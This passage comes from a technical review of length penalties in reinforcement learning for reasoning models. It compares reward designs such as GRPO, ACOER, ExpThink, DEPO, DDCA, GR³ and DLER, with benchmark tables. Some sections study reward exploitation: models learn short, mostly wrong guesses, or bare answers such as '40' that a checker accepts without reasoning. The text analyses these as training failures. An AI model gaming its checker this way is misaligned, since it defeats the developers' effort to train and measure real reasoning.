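Another problem concerns the reward itself. The analysis assumes $-\beta\ell$ for a wrong answer, which favours short ones. The formula printed for the $\beta$ runs is instead

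$$r = c + 0.3\,c\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1-c)\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

Under this formula, an empty wrong answer earns $-\beta$ and a wrong answer at the length limit earns 0, so longer wrong answers score higher. If training used the formula as printed, the term for wrong answers counteracted the collapse. The runs may have tested the intended penalty if the formula contains a misprint, but it is unclear from the paper which version the code used.

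The results do not clearly support the proposed cause under either reading. Run B, with no weight on wrong answers, followed almost the same path as the run at 0.01 up to step 800. The run with the largest weight collapsed last, which would make sense if the printed formula is right, because a larger $\beta$ would then do more to offset the bonus for short correct answers. Lee and colleagues attribute the timing to fluctuations early in training, and chance is a reasonable explanation because there was only one run at each positive weight.

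Every run in this set also had the 0.3 bonus for short correct answers. That bonus alone could have caused the collapses, as it apparently did in run B. The plain penalty has the sign assumed in the analysis, but it applies to correct answers too. None of the reward formulas in the paper penalises length only in wrong answers.

Two published methods in the comparison raise the same difficulty. GRPO-LEAD, as Lee and colleagues write it, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, yet it ended at 55.8%. ReCut gives a wrong answer of $|Y|$ tokens a reward of $-1/|Y|$, so longer wrong answers are penalized less, and it ended at 65.6%. Lee and colleagues report that all eight methods with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six others. Those counts add up to 14, but Lee and colleagues describe 11 designs, and the rewards as printed do not fall clearly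 into the two groups.

The collapsed policies also appear to have scored worse on the rewards used to train them. At step 400, the plain-penalty policy would have earned an average reward of at least $0.868 - 0.3 \times 3{,}279/8{,}192 = 0.748$ per problem on MATH-500. At step 1,200, its accuracy was 68.0%, so its average reward could not exceed 0.680 even without the length penalty. Run B's final accuracy of 59.6% would have earned at most 0.775 with the full brevity bonus, while the untrained model's accuracy would have earned 0.888 before any bonus. These are estimates because MATH-500 is not the training set, but the differences are large.

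Short wrong answers therefore probably did not maximize these rewards. Training may have produced them anyway because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Under the plain penalty, a difference of 20 tokens changes the reward by only 0.0007. But in a group where all the answers are correct or all are wrong, that difference can produce advantages as large as those that separate correct from wrong answers in mixed groups. The policy can then lose a lot of reward on some problems while making negligible gains on others. Liu, Dong and colleagues likewise argue in *DLER* that lost accuracy usually results from poor optimization.

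Lee and colleagues measured the share of groups with no variation in reward. It stayed below 35% in stable runs and passed 50% in collapsing runs, about 200 steps before accuracy fell. This could serve as a warning sign, but it is hard to reconcile with explosive updates, since a group with exactly equal rewards produces no update from the reward.

The safest conclusion, which is narrower than the paper's, is that rewarding brevity under GRPO can destroy a small model's reasoning and that exempting wrong answers does not reliably prevent it. Exempting them is still a sensible precaution, because the cancellation of $\beta$ follows from the algebra. How often collapse occurs is unknown, because the experiments cover one model and only the $\beta = 0$ design has a reported second seed. Each run took about 48 GPU-hours.

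### An adaptive bonus for correct answers

Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, gives wrong answers no length penalty and adjusts the brevity bonus for correct ones during training. A correct answer earns

$$r = 1 + \alpha_t\, g\!\left(\frac{\ell}{B_t}\right), \qquad g(x) = \frac{\ln(1 + 5(1-x))}{\ln 6}$$

The budget $B_t$ is 85% of the running average length of correct reasoning, with a minimum of 512 tokens. It shrinks as the model becomes more concise, so the bonus depends on length relative to recent answers rather than a fixed limit. The function $g$ is 1 for empty reasoning, 0.70 at half the budget and 0 at the full budget. The printed formula is undefined beyond 1.2 times the budget, which is only 2% above the running average, so the implementation presumably caps the ratio.

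The weight $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02 and can range from 0.01 to 0.50. After a 200-step warm-up, it rises by 2% at each adjustment as long as accuracy holds. If the moving average of accuracy has fallen by two percentage points or more over 100 steps, $\alpha_t$ drops by 5%.

ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, compared with 88.8% and 5,553 tokens before training. It used about as many tokens as run A and scored much higher on the harder benchmarks. Accuracy was unchanged or slightly higher at the four easier levels of MATH-500, but at the hardest level it fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, while responses shrank from 8,404 tokens to 3,986.

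That fall could be an early sign of over-shortening or just noise, since it amounts to only a few problems. On MATH-Hard, which has 1,324 difficult problems, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1%. Lee and colleagues say that ACOER's small accuracy gains over stable alternatives are not statistically significant.

The adjustable weight also has less control than it seems to have. When every answer in a group is correct, $\alpha_t$ cancels just as $\beta$ did:

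$$A_i = \frac{g_i - \bar g}{\sigma_g}$$

Reducing $\alpha_t$ from 0.50 to 0.01 would therefore weaken the pressure in mixed groups but hardly change it on problems the model always solves. Lee and colleagues also report a single run of ACOER. One successful run is weak evidence that the adjustment prevents collapse, because a fixed bonus lasted 1,200 steps in one of its two runs.

### When a long correct answer earns nothing

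*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different way that penalties can produce short wrong answers. Its method records the length of the shortest correct answer found so far for each training problem. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 if it is at most 10% longer than that record, and a smaller reward if it exceeds that limit. Wrong answers get 0 regardless of length.

They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, another small reasoning model, with four values of the reduced reward. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens:

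| Reward for a long correct answer | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81.0%; 4,636 | 27.9%; 12,019 |
| 0 | 43.6%; 314 | 7.9%; 1,510 |
| 0.3 | 70.4%; 651 | 16.9%; 2,781 |
| 0.5 | 82.2%; 1,417 | 28.8%; 5,350 |
| 0.7 | 84.8%; 2,343 | 35.8%; 7,557 |

When long correct answers received no reward, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by almost half. Bian and colleagues explain that long correct answers then received the same reward as wrong ones, so the model learned to give very short answers that were mostly wrong. When long correct answers received half the full reward, the model kept its accuracy and used less than a third of the original tokens.

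A simple comparison shows why the amount matters so much. Suppose a long solution is correct with probability $p_{\text{long}}$ and an answer short enough for full reward is correct with probability $p_{\text{short}}$. If the long solution earns $q$ when correct, the short answer has the higher average reward whenever

$$p_{\text{short}} > q\,p_{\text{long}}$$

If the long solution succeeds 90% of the time, a short answer earns more reward on average when its success rate is above 63% at $q = 0.7$, 45% at $q = 0.5$, or 27% at $q = 0.3$. At $q = 0$, any chance of success is enough, so guessing earns more on average than a reliable solution that runs too long. Short and mostly wrong answers can therefore be the best response to this reward, unlike the collapses under the plain penalty.

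The running record makes this worse. If the model once guesses correctly in 60 tokens, only answers of up to 66 tokens get full reward on that problem from then on, because the record never increases. If longer correct solutions get half reward, they still score well above wrong answers, but if they get zero, one lucky guess removes all credit for solving the problem properly.

The collapse also did not depend on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Bian and colleagues instead divide by the number of correct answers in the group. When they switched to the usual GRPO formula at half reward, responses got longer on every benchmark, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 77.4%.

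These results are evidence against another of Lee and colleagues' claims, that penalties with a threshold are stable because the reward is flat on each side. GRPO learns from differences in reward between sampled answers, and two answers on opposite sides of a threshold still receive different rewards. The *ExpThink* threshold tightens during training, which makes it a harsher test than a fixed threshold, but the result shows that a stepped reward can be as destructive as a gradual penalty.

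Choosing among these models by efficiency alone would have selected the least accurate one. Bian and colleagues report that accuracy per thousand tokens, averaged across five benchmarks, was 7.2 for the untrained model, 23.3 with half reward and 61.4 with zero reward, because token counts fell even faster than accuracy.

### Length collapse without a length penalty

Rewarding correct answers can cause length collapse even without a length penalty, if a bare answer earns full credit. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) studies this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

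One of the problems asks for an angle in a geometric figure. The model sometimes answered "40" with no reasoning, and the checker accepted it. GRPO made such responses more likely, and the model began to answer other problems the same way. Over 58 steps, the average response fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7, with most of the drop in the first 20 steps. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500, from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC, a set of school competition problems, and from 30.7% to 21.9% on OlympiadBench. Length fell before accuracy did, so a developer could have used the sudden drop in length as an early warning.

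GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65, while each wrong answer gets −0.38. This paper's version of GRPO also averages over the tokens in each answer, so at the same advantage, a token in a 10-token answer has 50 times the weight of one in a 500-token answer. When the rare success is a bare number, both features reinforce answering without reasoning.

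An error in the answer key can have a similar effect. Another harmful problem in the paper asks for the total cost of pills taken over 14 days, but the key gives the cost for a single day. The checker therefore gives full reward to a response that omits the final multiplication and no reward to a complete solution. The paper does not report how much shorter the responses to this problem became.

Training on a single problem is an extreme case, since a normal training set would dilute the effect of any one example. Some of the ten hard problems tried separately in the paper also improved the model's results on other problems. The shortening that Fatemi and colleagues saw on unsolvable problems had a different cause, because no answer to those problems earned any reward.

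The same weakness exists outside mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. They point out that a model rewarded only for its final answer can choose the correct option without listening closely or reasoning soundly, so they also scored the reasoning on criteria such as whether it refers to evidence in the recording. Because longer reasoning tends to meet more of these criteria, they added a length penalty.

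Yu and colleagues report that reasoning length stabilized, with neither "degenerate collapse" nor unbounded growth. Their penalty applies to both correct and wrong answers, like the plain penalty that led to collapse in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because Yu and colleagues also score the reasoning, and that score can vary even when every answer in a group is wrong. The length penalty is then not the only source of variation in the group, so its weight does not cancel, and a longer answer with better reasoning can still score higher than a shorter one.

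## Penalty designs meant to prevent over-shortening

A fixed penalty per token applies equally to a routine sum and an olympiad problem. Researchers have tried to prevent over-shortening by changing which problems carry a penalty, what they compare an answer's length with, how they combine the penalty with the reward, and how they train the model. Nearly all the experiments use mathematics problems with checked answers. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model more accurate, so a penalised model can be more accurate than it was before training and still be less accurate than one trained without a penalty.

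### Penalising length less on hard problems

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, apply a length reward only when the share of correct answers in a group reaches a chosen threshold. Each correct answer then receives

$$r_{\text{length}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the correct answers, $\lambda$ sets the scale, and the clip keeps the result between two limits. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would favour longer answers if $\lambda$ is positive, but the text describes a reward for shorter ones. Problems below the threshold carry no length reward, so the model can reason about them at length.

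The method also uses data that GRPO otherwise wastes. Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem in two training sets, and only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other produced both correct and wrong answers. The rest provide no training signal when the reward depends only on correctness. A length reward gives different scores to correct answers of different lengths, but GRPO's normalisation cancels $\lambda$ whenever the clip is inactive, so even a mild length reward has full strength on the easiest problems.

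Results on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, fit this concern. With responses capped at 4,096 tokens in training, the length reward cut the average length on four benchmarks from 6,057 to 4,839 tokens, while accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.8%. Accuracy hardly changed on AIME 2024, a hard competition, going from 40.3% to 39.9%. On the easier MATH-500, it fell from 87.3% to 83.6% as responses shrank by 40%. Training with the same cap but no length reward left MATH-500 accuracy at 87.6%, so the length reward probably caused the loss. A cap of 8,192 tokens worked better. Responses became 26% shorter, and Mu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed close to the original.

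*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* weakens the penalty gradually instead of switching it off. Its method, DEPO, gives each correct answer

$$r_{\text{length}} = -\alpha\left(1 - e^{-\alpha\delta}\right)\frac{\ell_i - \mu_C}{\sigma_C}$$

where $\delta$ is the number of correct answers in the group, and $\mu_C$ and $\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of their lengths. Wrong answers get no length term. With eight answers and $\alpha = 0.2$, as in the experiments, a correct answer one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.16 if all eight are correct and 0.07 if only two are.

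DEPO then limits the advantages so that a length penalty cannot give a correct answer a negative advantage. Four correct answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens would normally get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. DEPO raises the two negative values to the smallest positive one, 0.45, so training reinforces all four answers and the shortest one most. It also caps the advantage of a wrong answer at zero. Without that cap, a wrong answer could get a positive advantage just for scoring better than responses that ran past the maximum length and scored −1.

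DEPO also reduces the advantage of reasoning that comes after the sentence where a response first reaches the correct answer. A separate 7-billion-parameter model finds that sentence. The reduction grows with the number of redundant steps but never exceeds half, so training still reinforces the extra checking, but less strongly.

Each cell below gives accuracy and average tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model:

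| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.6%; 10,670 | 39.8%; 11,068 | 87.8%; 5,794 | 92.8%; 3,601 |
| GRPO without a length penalty | 55.0%; 9,913 | 42.0%; 10,709 | 88.1%; 5,613 | 93.4%; 3,527 |
| DEPO | 52.7%; 6,580 | 39.2%; 7,092 | 90.5%; 3,215 | 94.4%; 2,318 |

DEPO did better than plain GRPO on the two easier benchmarks and worse on the two hard ones, even though its penalty is weaker on hard problems. The paper suggests that aggressive shortening may have removed steps those problems need. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DEPO also scored below GRPO on AIME, by 2.7 and 2.5 points.

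Another option is to let the user choose the penalty level. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* trains with several levels and lets the prompt select one. The paper reports that this cuts token use by about half, with little or no loss of accuracy, compared with the supervised fine-tuned model. However, the user has to judge how much reasoning a question needs.

### Comparing correct answers with each other

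*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang et al., 2026) gives two reasons why mixing a length penalty into the correctness reward lowers accuracy, using a reward of $1 - \gamma\ell_i$ for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. First, wrong answers pull down the group's average reward, so a correct answer's length is compared with a figure lower than the true average for correct answers. Second, a fixed $\gamma$ suits neither easy nor hard problems.

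Their formula for the advantage of a correct answer, before any division by the standard deviation, can be rearranged as

$$A_i = (1-p)(1-\gamma\mu_C) - \gamma(\ell_i - \mu_C)$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers. The second term already compares the answer with the average correct one, and $p$ does not appear in it. Wrong answers therefore don't add to the pressure to prefer a shorter correct answer over a longer one. The penalty does reduce the credit for being correct, through the factor $1 - \gamma\mu_C$. If the average correct answer loses 0.3 of its reward to the penalty, it also loses 30% of its advantage, which may matter on hard problems with long solutions.

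The remedy, which Peng and colleagues call DDCA, calculates the advantages for correctness and length separately:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{correct}} - \beta\,p\,(s_i - \bar s_{-i}), \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_i-\mu_C)/\sigma_C}}$$

Here $s_i$ rises from 0 to 1 as a correct answer gets longer relative to the other correct ones, $\bar s_{-i}$ is the average of $s$ over those others, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the length term. Wrong answers have no length term. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and $\beta = 0.2$. Each gets an advantage of 0.86 for correctness, and length changes it by about 0.02. DDCA does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so $\beta$ doesn't cancel when every answer is correct.

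They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 2,470 competition problems and also tested DDCA with each of its two changes removed. RLOO, the unpenalised method in the table, compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. Cells again show accuracy and average token count.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.2%; 1,683 | 85.0%; 4,662 | 21.9%; 12,158 |
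| RLOO without a length penalty | 85.1%; 1,921 | 86.1%; 4,166 | 25.0%; 11,202 |
| GRPO with a plain penalty | 76.1%; 421 | 84.3%; 3,069 | 23.3%; 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0%; 1,211 | 86.2%; 3,248 | 26.5%; 9,616 |
| DDCA with the same penalty at every difficulty | not reported | 86.3%; 3,044 | 21.9%; 8,992 |
| DDCA with wrong answers in the length comparison | not reported | 86.5%; 3,973 | 25.4%; 11,111 |

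The experiment supports adjusting for difficulty, since a fixed penalty removed the whole gain on AIME 2025. But AIME has only 30 problems, so a 4.6-point difference is between one and two problems. The claim about wrong answers has less support. Including them made responses longer on both benchmarks, whereas an exaggerated penalty should have made them shorter. In discussing this result, Peng and colleagues say that wrong answers weaken the length signal, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument.

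The plain penalty hurt accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. A second model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, fell from 86.9% to 77.2% accuracy there as its responses shrank from 1,700 to 224 tokens. GRPO's normalisation of all-correct groups could cause this drop, but a penalty that is too weak on easy problems would not.

Li and colleagues found a more severe case when they tested a penalty by Arora and Zanette with GRPO. The penalty applies only to correct answers and, like DEPO and DDCA, measures length in standard deviations, so a few tokens on an easy question can count as much as hundreds on a harder one. MATH-500 accuracy was 87.2% without the penalty, 76.0% at a penalty strength of 0.01, and 60.5% at a strength of 0.2. AIME 2024 accuracy stayed at about 41% in all three cases.

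One problem asks for the result of rotating 7 + 2i by 90 degrees around the origin, which is −2 + 7i. The model wrote only one line of incorrect trigonometry and answered −2i. Exempting wrong answers from the length penalty did not prevent this, because the pressure to shorten came from comparisons among short correct answers.

### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Li and colleagues' method, GR³, multiplies the reward $R$ by a factor that depends on length:

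$$R' = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length of all answers in the group, correct or wrong. With $\alpha = 0.33$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75, one twice as long earns 0.60, and one half as long earns 0.86. Because the penalty is multiplied, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. If it were subtracted instead, a wrong answer could raise its reward by getting shorter.

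Li and colleagues show in an appendix, however, that for a reward of 0 or 1, multiplication has the same effect as subtracting a penalty from correct answers only. The design's benefits in mathematics must therefore come from its other parts. Dividing by the average length instead of the standard deviation keeps the effect of a difference of a few tokens small. They also discard groups in which every answer gets the highest reward, because in such groups some correct answers must have negative advantages no matter how small $\alpha$ is.

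To choose $\alpha$, they run a short trial at the start of training. They look for the largest value at which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage. They then keep $\alpha$ fixed, whereas Lee and colleagues' ACOER adjusts its bonus throughout training. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the choice was 0.33:

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
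|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0%; 16,531 | 83.9%; 5,399 |
| GRPO without a length penalty | 39.6%; 13,054 | 85.6%; 7,138 |
| GR³, $\alpha = 1.00$ | 34.9%; 6,316 | 83.0%; 848 |
| GR³, $\alpha = 0.50$ | 40.5%; 7,923 | 87.1%; 1,705 |
| GR³, $\alpha = 0.33$ | 45.2%; 8,381 | 89.3%; 2,214 |
| GR³, $\alpha = 0.20$ | 45.1%; 10,174 | 88.9%; 2,838 |
| GR³, $\alpha = 0.10$ | 43.2%; 10,759 | 88.2%; 3,419 |

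Multiplying the reward does not prevent over-shortening if the factor is too strong. At $\alpha = 1$, responses to MATH-500 became 84% shorter and accuracy fell slightly below the starting model's. On AIME 2024 the model improved, but only by about half as much as with plain GRPO. Results varied much less with $\alpha$ between 0.10 and 0.33, and all three settings in that range beat plain GRPO on both benchmarks with fewer tokens.

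### Changing the training instead of the penalty

DLER uses one of the simplest penalties, a reward of zero for any response over 4,000 tokens. Its developers, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, attribute lost accuracy to three training problems and give a remedy for each.

The first problem is noise in the advantages. Cutting responses off early produces many zero rewards, and the variance of the advantages was 0.40 with a 4,000-token limit, compared with 0.29 at 16,000. DLER still subtracts each group's average reward, but divides the result by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 3 points with responses of roughly the same length.

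The model's reasoning also loses variety, because GRPO ignores a token's contribution once its probability has changed too much in one update. This affected only about 1% of tokens, but many were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. DLER raises the upper limit on this change so that the model can still learn to use them.

Many prompts still give no useful signal. At the start of training, all 16 responses received zero reward for nearly half the prompts, mostly because they ran past the limit. Later, all 16 received full reward for about 40% of prompts. DLER discards both kinds of prompt and samples others until the batch is full. Average response length settled near 2,000 tokens without this filter, although the limit was 4,000. When the filter was used, length fell quickly and then rose again as the model used more of the limit.

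Liu and colleagues say that easy prompts dominated the unfiltered batches and the model overfitted to short answers. But their formula gives zero advantages when all 16 responses to a prompt earn the same reward, so those prompts cannot directly teach the model to be brief. Filtering puts more informative prompts in each batch and changes the standard deviation that scales the updates. Either change could have affected length, so the experiment shows that filtering helped but doesn't establish why.

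A preliminary experiment by Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, also suggests that training settings can shorten responses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on batches of 512 prompts, split into updates of 32. Responses began to shrink, and scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 fell. When they instead generated responses to 64 prompts at a time and used them all in one update, length grew and scores stayed stable. In the first setting, the model had already been updated several times before it learned from the later responses in each batch.

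With all three remedies, DLER cut the average length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens across five benchmarks. Accuracy rose on all five, though only from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024. Liu and colleagues then used the same recipe with several more elaborate penalties, which gave different trade-offs between length and accuracy, but none was better than plain truncation on both.

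Other results are less favourable. Li and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter DLER model and found that it scored lower than the starting model on AIME 2024 (49.5% compared with 52.4%) and AIME 2025 (35.6% compared with 39.4%), but higher on MATH-500 and AMC 2023. Their own GRPO run without a length penalty reached 57.1% on AIME 2024, so the loss in accuracy looks larger when DLER is compared with unpenalised training.

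Liu and colleagues also report that the accuracy of a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024 as its responses shrank from 9,899 to 3,867 tokens. They attribute the drop to public training data that was too easy for the model. Scaling the largest quarter of the weight changes by 0.7 and adding only those to the original model restored accuracy to 66.7%, with responses of 5,013 tokens. Because responses also became longer, it remains unclear whether poor data or too little reasoning caused the drop.

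They also tried adjusting the limit for difficulty, with 2,000 tokens for problems the model solves more than half the time and 4,000 for the rest. This saved a further 238 tokens on average for the 7-billion-parameter model, but lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 by 1.7 points.

### Accuracy across penalty strengths

A developer of a new penalty usually compares it with other methods at one or two settings. Nohara and colleagues, who did not propose any of the penalties they tested, trained models at many strengths under matched conditions. They used three small models, four mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks. One of the penalties, ALP, gives an answer the reward

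$$r = c - \beta\,\ell\,\max\left(p, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $p$ is the share of correct answers, and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The penalty weakens as problems get harder but never disappears, and it applies to wrong answers too. They also tested Arora and Zanette's penalty, this time without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and DRPO, which gives shorter correct answers more weight in training.

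In many cases accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Under ALP, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens without a penalty. A moderate penalty can therefore improve accuracy, while a stronger one reduces it. All three penalties produced this pattern on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so it does not depend on one formula.

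The exceptions were on AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics benchmarks, where accuracy kept rising with length for two of the models. It rose from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and any penalty strong enough to shorten their responses reduced accuracy. On the other mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B also did about as well or slightly better without a penalty.

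Nohara and colleagues checked whether strongly penalised models did worse only because they had processed fewer tokens in training. They gave every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model the same computing time, so the penalised runs could take more steps, but those with strong penalties still did worse. Doubling the maximum response length during testing also did not remove the decline among the longest responses.

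They then sampled many answers to each problem to see why accuracy fell for both very short and very long responses. The most frequent answer was correct less often when responses were short. Among the longest responses, it was correct most often, but more individual answers differed from it. Very short reasoning therefore made the model less likely to settle on the right answer, while very long reasoning made its individual answers less consistent.

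Nohara and colleagues found that the best penalty strength varied across methods and models, so developers can't copy a single setting from the study. One of the methods, GFPO, samples extra answers and trains only on the shortest. When the researchers sampled 16 answers and kept eight, responses grew longer. They suggest this happened because discarding long answers also removes long wrong ones, which the model would otherwise learn to avoid.

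### Penalties in published training recipes

Two widely cited training recipes from 2025 combine a length penalty with checked answers. Li and colleagues give both formulas. DAPO uses a soft limit:

$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le \ell_T - \ell_C \\[2pt] -\dfrac{\ell - (\ell_T - \ell_C)}{\ell_C} & \ell_T - \ell_C < \ell \le \ell_T \\[4pt] -1 & \ell > \ell_T \end{cases}$$

If the length limit $\ell_T$ is 16,000 tokens and the penalty rises over the last $\ell_C = 4{,}000$, a response incurs no penalty up to 12,000 tokens, 0.5 at 14,000, and the full penalty from 16,000. Shortening a response that is already under 12,000 tokens brings no benefit under this penalty, so a high limit mainly discourages excessively long responses. A limit too low for a hard problem would still favour stopping too soon.

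The length penalty used to train Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, compares each answer's length with the shortest and longest in its group. For correct answers, the length term falls from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. Wrong answers get no bonus, but those in the longer half of the range lose up to 0.5. The term depends only on an answer's position in the range, so a 10-token gap between the shortest and longest answers can change the reward as much as a 10,000-token gap. In a group with no correct answers, the longer ones still lose reward, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. Li and colleagues say that training collapsed when they tried this penalty, but they give no figures.

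NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano, described earlier, adjusts a learned reward for length instead.

### Answers without a correctness check

Most of these designs cannot be used unchanged for open-ended answers because they depend on judging answers correct or wrong. DEPO, DDCA, ALP and the length reward in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* estimate difficulty from the share of correct answers. Arora and Zanette's penalty and DRPO treat correct and wrong answers differently. DEPO must also find the point where a response first reaches the correct answer, and an essay or advice may have no such point. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested DDCA on open-ended writing.

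A token limit, DLER's batch-wide normalisation and its higher update limit can all be used without a checker. DLER's filter would do little with a learned reward model, however, because graded scores are seldom identical across a whole group. Liu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so their results do not show whether DLER would protect the quality of ordinary answers.

GR³ is the only one of the new designs here that its developers tested with both kinds of reward. Because it multiplies the reward by a smaller factor for longer answers, the reward must never be negative. Otherwise, the smaller factor would raise a score such as −3 and favour longer answers. Li and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the score of a reference answer and converting the difference to a number between 0 and 1. They trained Qwen3-4B as well as the Qwen3-8B model described earlier. On Arena-Hard, Qwen3-4B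 scored 85.8 with 2,374 tokens when trained using GRPO without length control, and 85.9 with 1,377 tokens when trained using GR³.

These experiments used $\alpha = 0.00133$, about 250 times smaller than the 0.33 chosen for mathematics. A likely reason is that the conversion compresses high scores. Answers that score 7 and 8 points above the reference get rewards of 0.9991 and 0.9997, a difference of only 0.0006. If the average length is 1,500 tokens, even this small $\alpha$ lowers the reward of a 2,000-token answer by about 0.0009 more than that of a 1,000-token one. The shorter answer would then get the higher reward even if it scored 7 and the longer one scored 8. This compression would also fit the course of the training, in which responses first grew and later shrank as the rewards improved.

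Li and colleagues did not report results for other values of $\alpha$ with the learned reward, so it is unclear how much stronger the penalty could be before answers lost useful content. Weng and colleagues' independent results, described earlier, were also less favourable to GR³.

One substitute for a correctness check is to set a threshold on the learned score and penalize length only in answers above it. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds. All of them gave lower rewards than GRPO without length control, and responses became shorter than the starting model's. They attribute these results to the sudden change at the threshold, where an answer that improves just enough to cross it starts to lose reward for its length.

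## Removing length bias from the reward instead of penalising length

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a judgment of quality and a bonus that depends only on length:

$$R(x,y) = Q(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

Subtracting a fixed penalty per token gives $Q(x,y) + b(|y|) - \lambda|y|$. The two length terms cancel only if every token adds exactly $\lambda$ to the bonus $b(|y|)$. Suppose the bonus is 0.01 per token for the first 100 tokens and zero after that. A penalty of 0.01 per token then exactly cancels the bonus for a 100-token answer. But a 300-token answer gets a bonus of 1 and a deduction of 3, so its score goes from 1 point too high to 2 points too low.

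Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested a flat penalty of 0.001 per character on 33 reward models, using RewardBench, a benchmark with a better and a worse answer to each prompt. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.293 to 0.209, and they report that the penalty made reward models score shorter outputs higher. It didn't help some models, because one penalty cannot suit scores on different scales. But it noticeably improved accuracy overall, and a penalty tuned to each model might have done better.

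The alternative is to remove $b$ from the reward and train the policy without a length penalty. This is difficult because nobody observes $Q$ and $b$ separately. If longer answers are better on average, part of the relation between score and length comes from $Q$, and removing the whole relation biases the reward towards short answers.

### Balancing the preference data

The simplest correction is to balance the preference data so that length alone no longer predicts which answer was preferred. Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs into 10-token bins by the difference in length between the two answers. If, for example, pairs whose preferred answer was 20 tokens longer outnumbered pairs whose preferred answer was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs at random from the larger group until the two groups were equal.

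They also tried two less direct changes. One added 25% more pairs, each setting a dispreferred answer to the prompt against a preferred answer to some other prompt, with the answer to the right prompt labelled as better. The other kept only about half the data, the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence. Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy and its correlation with length:

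| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 61.5%; 0.72 | 70%; 0.55 | 80%; 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%; −0.13 | 61.9%; −0.09 | 73.1%; 0.62 |
| With mismatched pairs added | 62.5%; 0.35 | 72.6%; 0.37 | 80%; 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%; 0.67 | 59.5%; 0.31 | 77.2%; 0.57 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but also most of the reward model's accuracy above chance. Its accuracy was 52.6%, lower than the 55.7% achieved by always picking the longer answer. The loss of data probably doesn't explain this, because balancing needs to remove only about a ninth of the pairs if the imbalance runs the same way at every length difference. More likely, the reward model had learned little except length, as the earlier results on WebGPT suggest.

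PPO with these reward models gave the following average lengths in tokens and win rates against standard PPO:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100; 42% | 203; 42% | 59; 37% |
| Standard data | 230; 50% | 257; 50% | 94; 50% |
| Balanced by length | not reported | 148; 57% | 82; 44% |
| With mismatched pairs added | 139; 49% | 256; 58% | 112; 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141; 44% | 244; 44% | 97; 50% |

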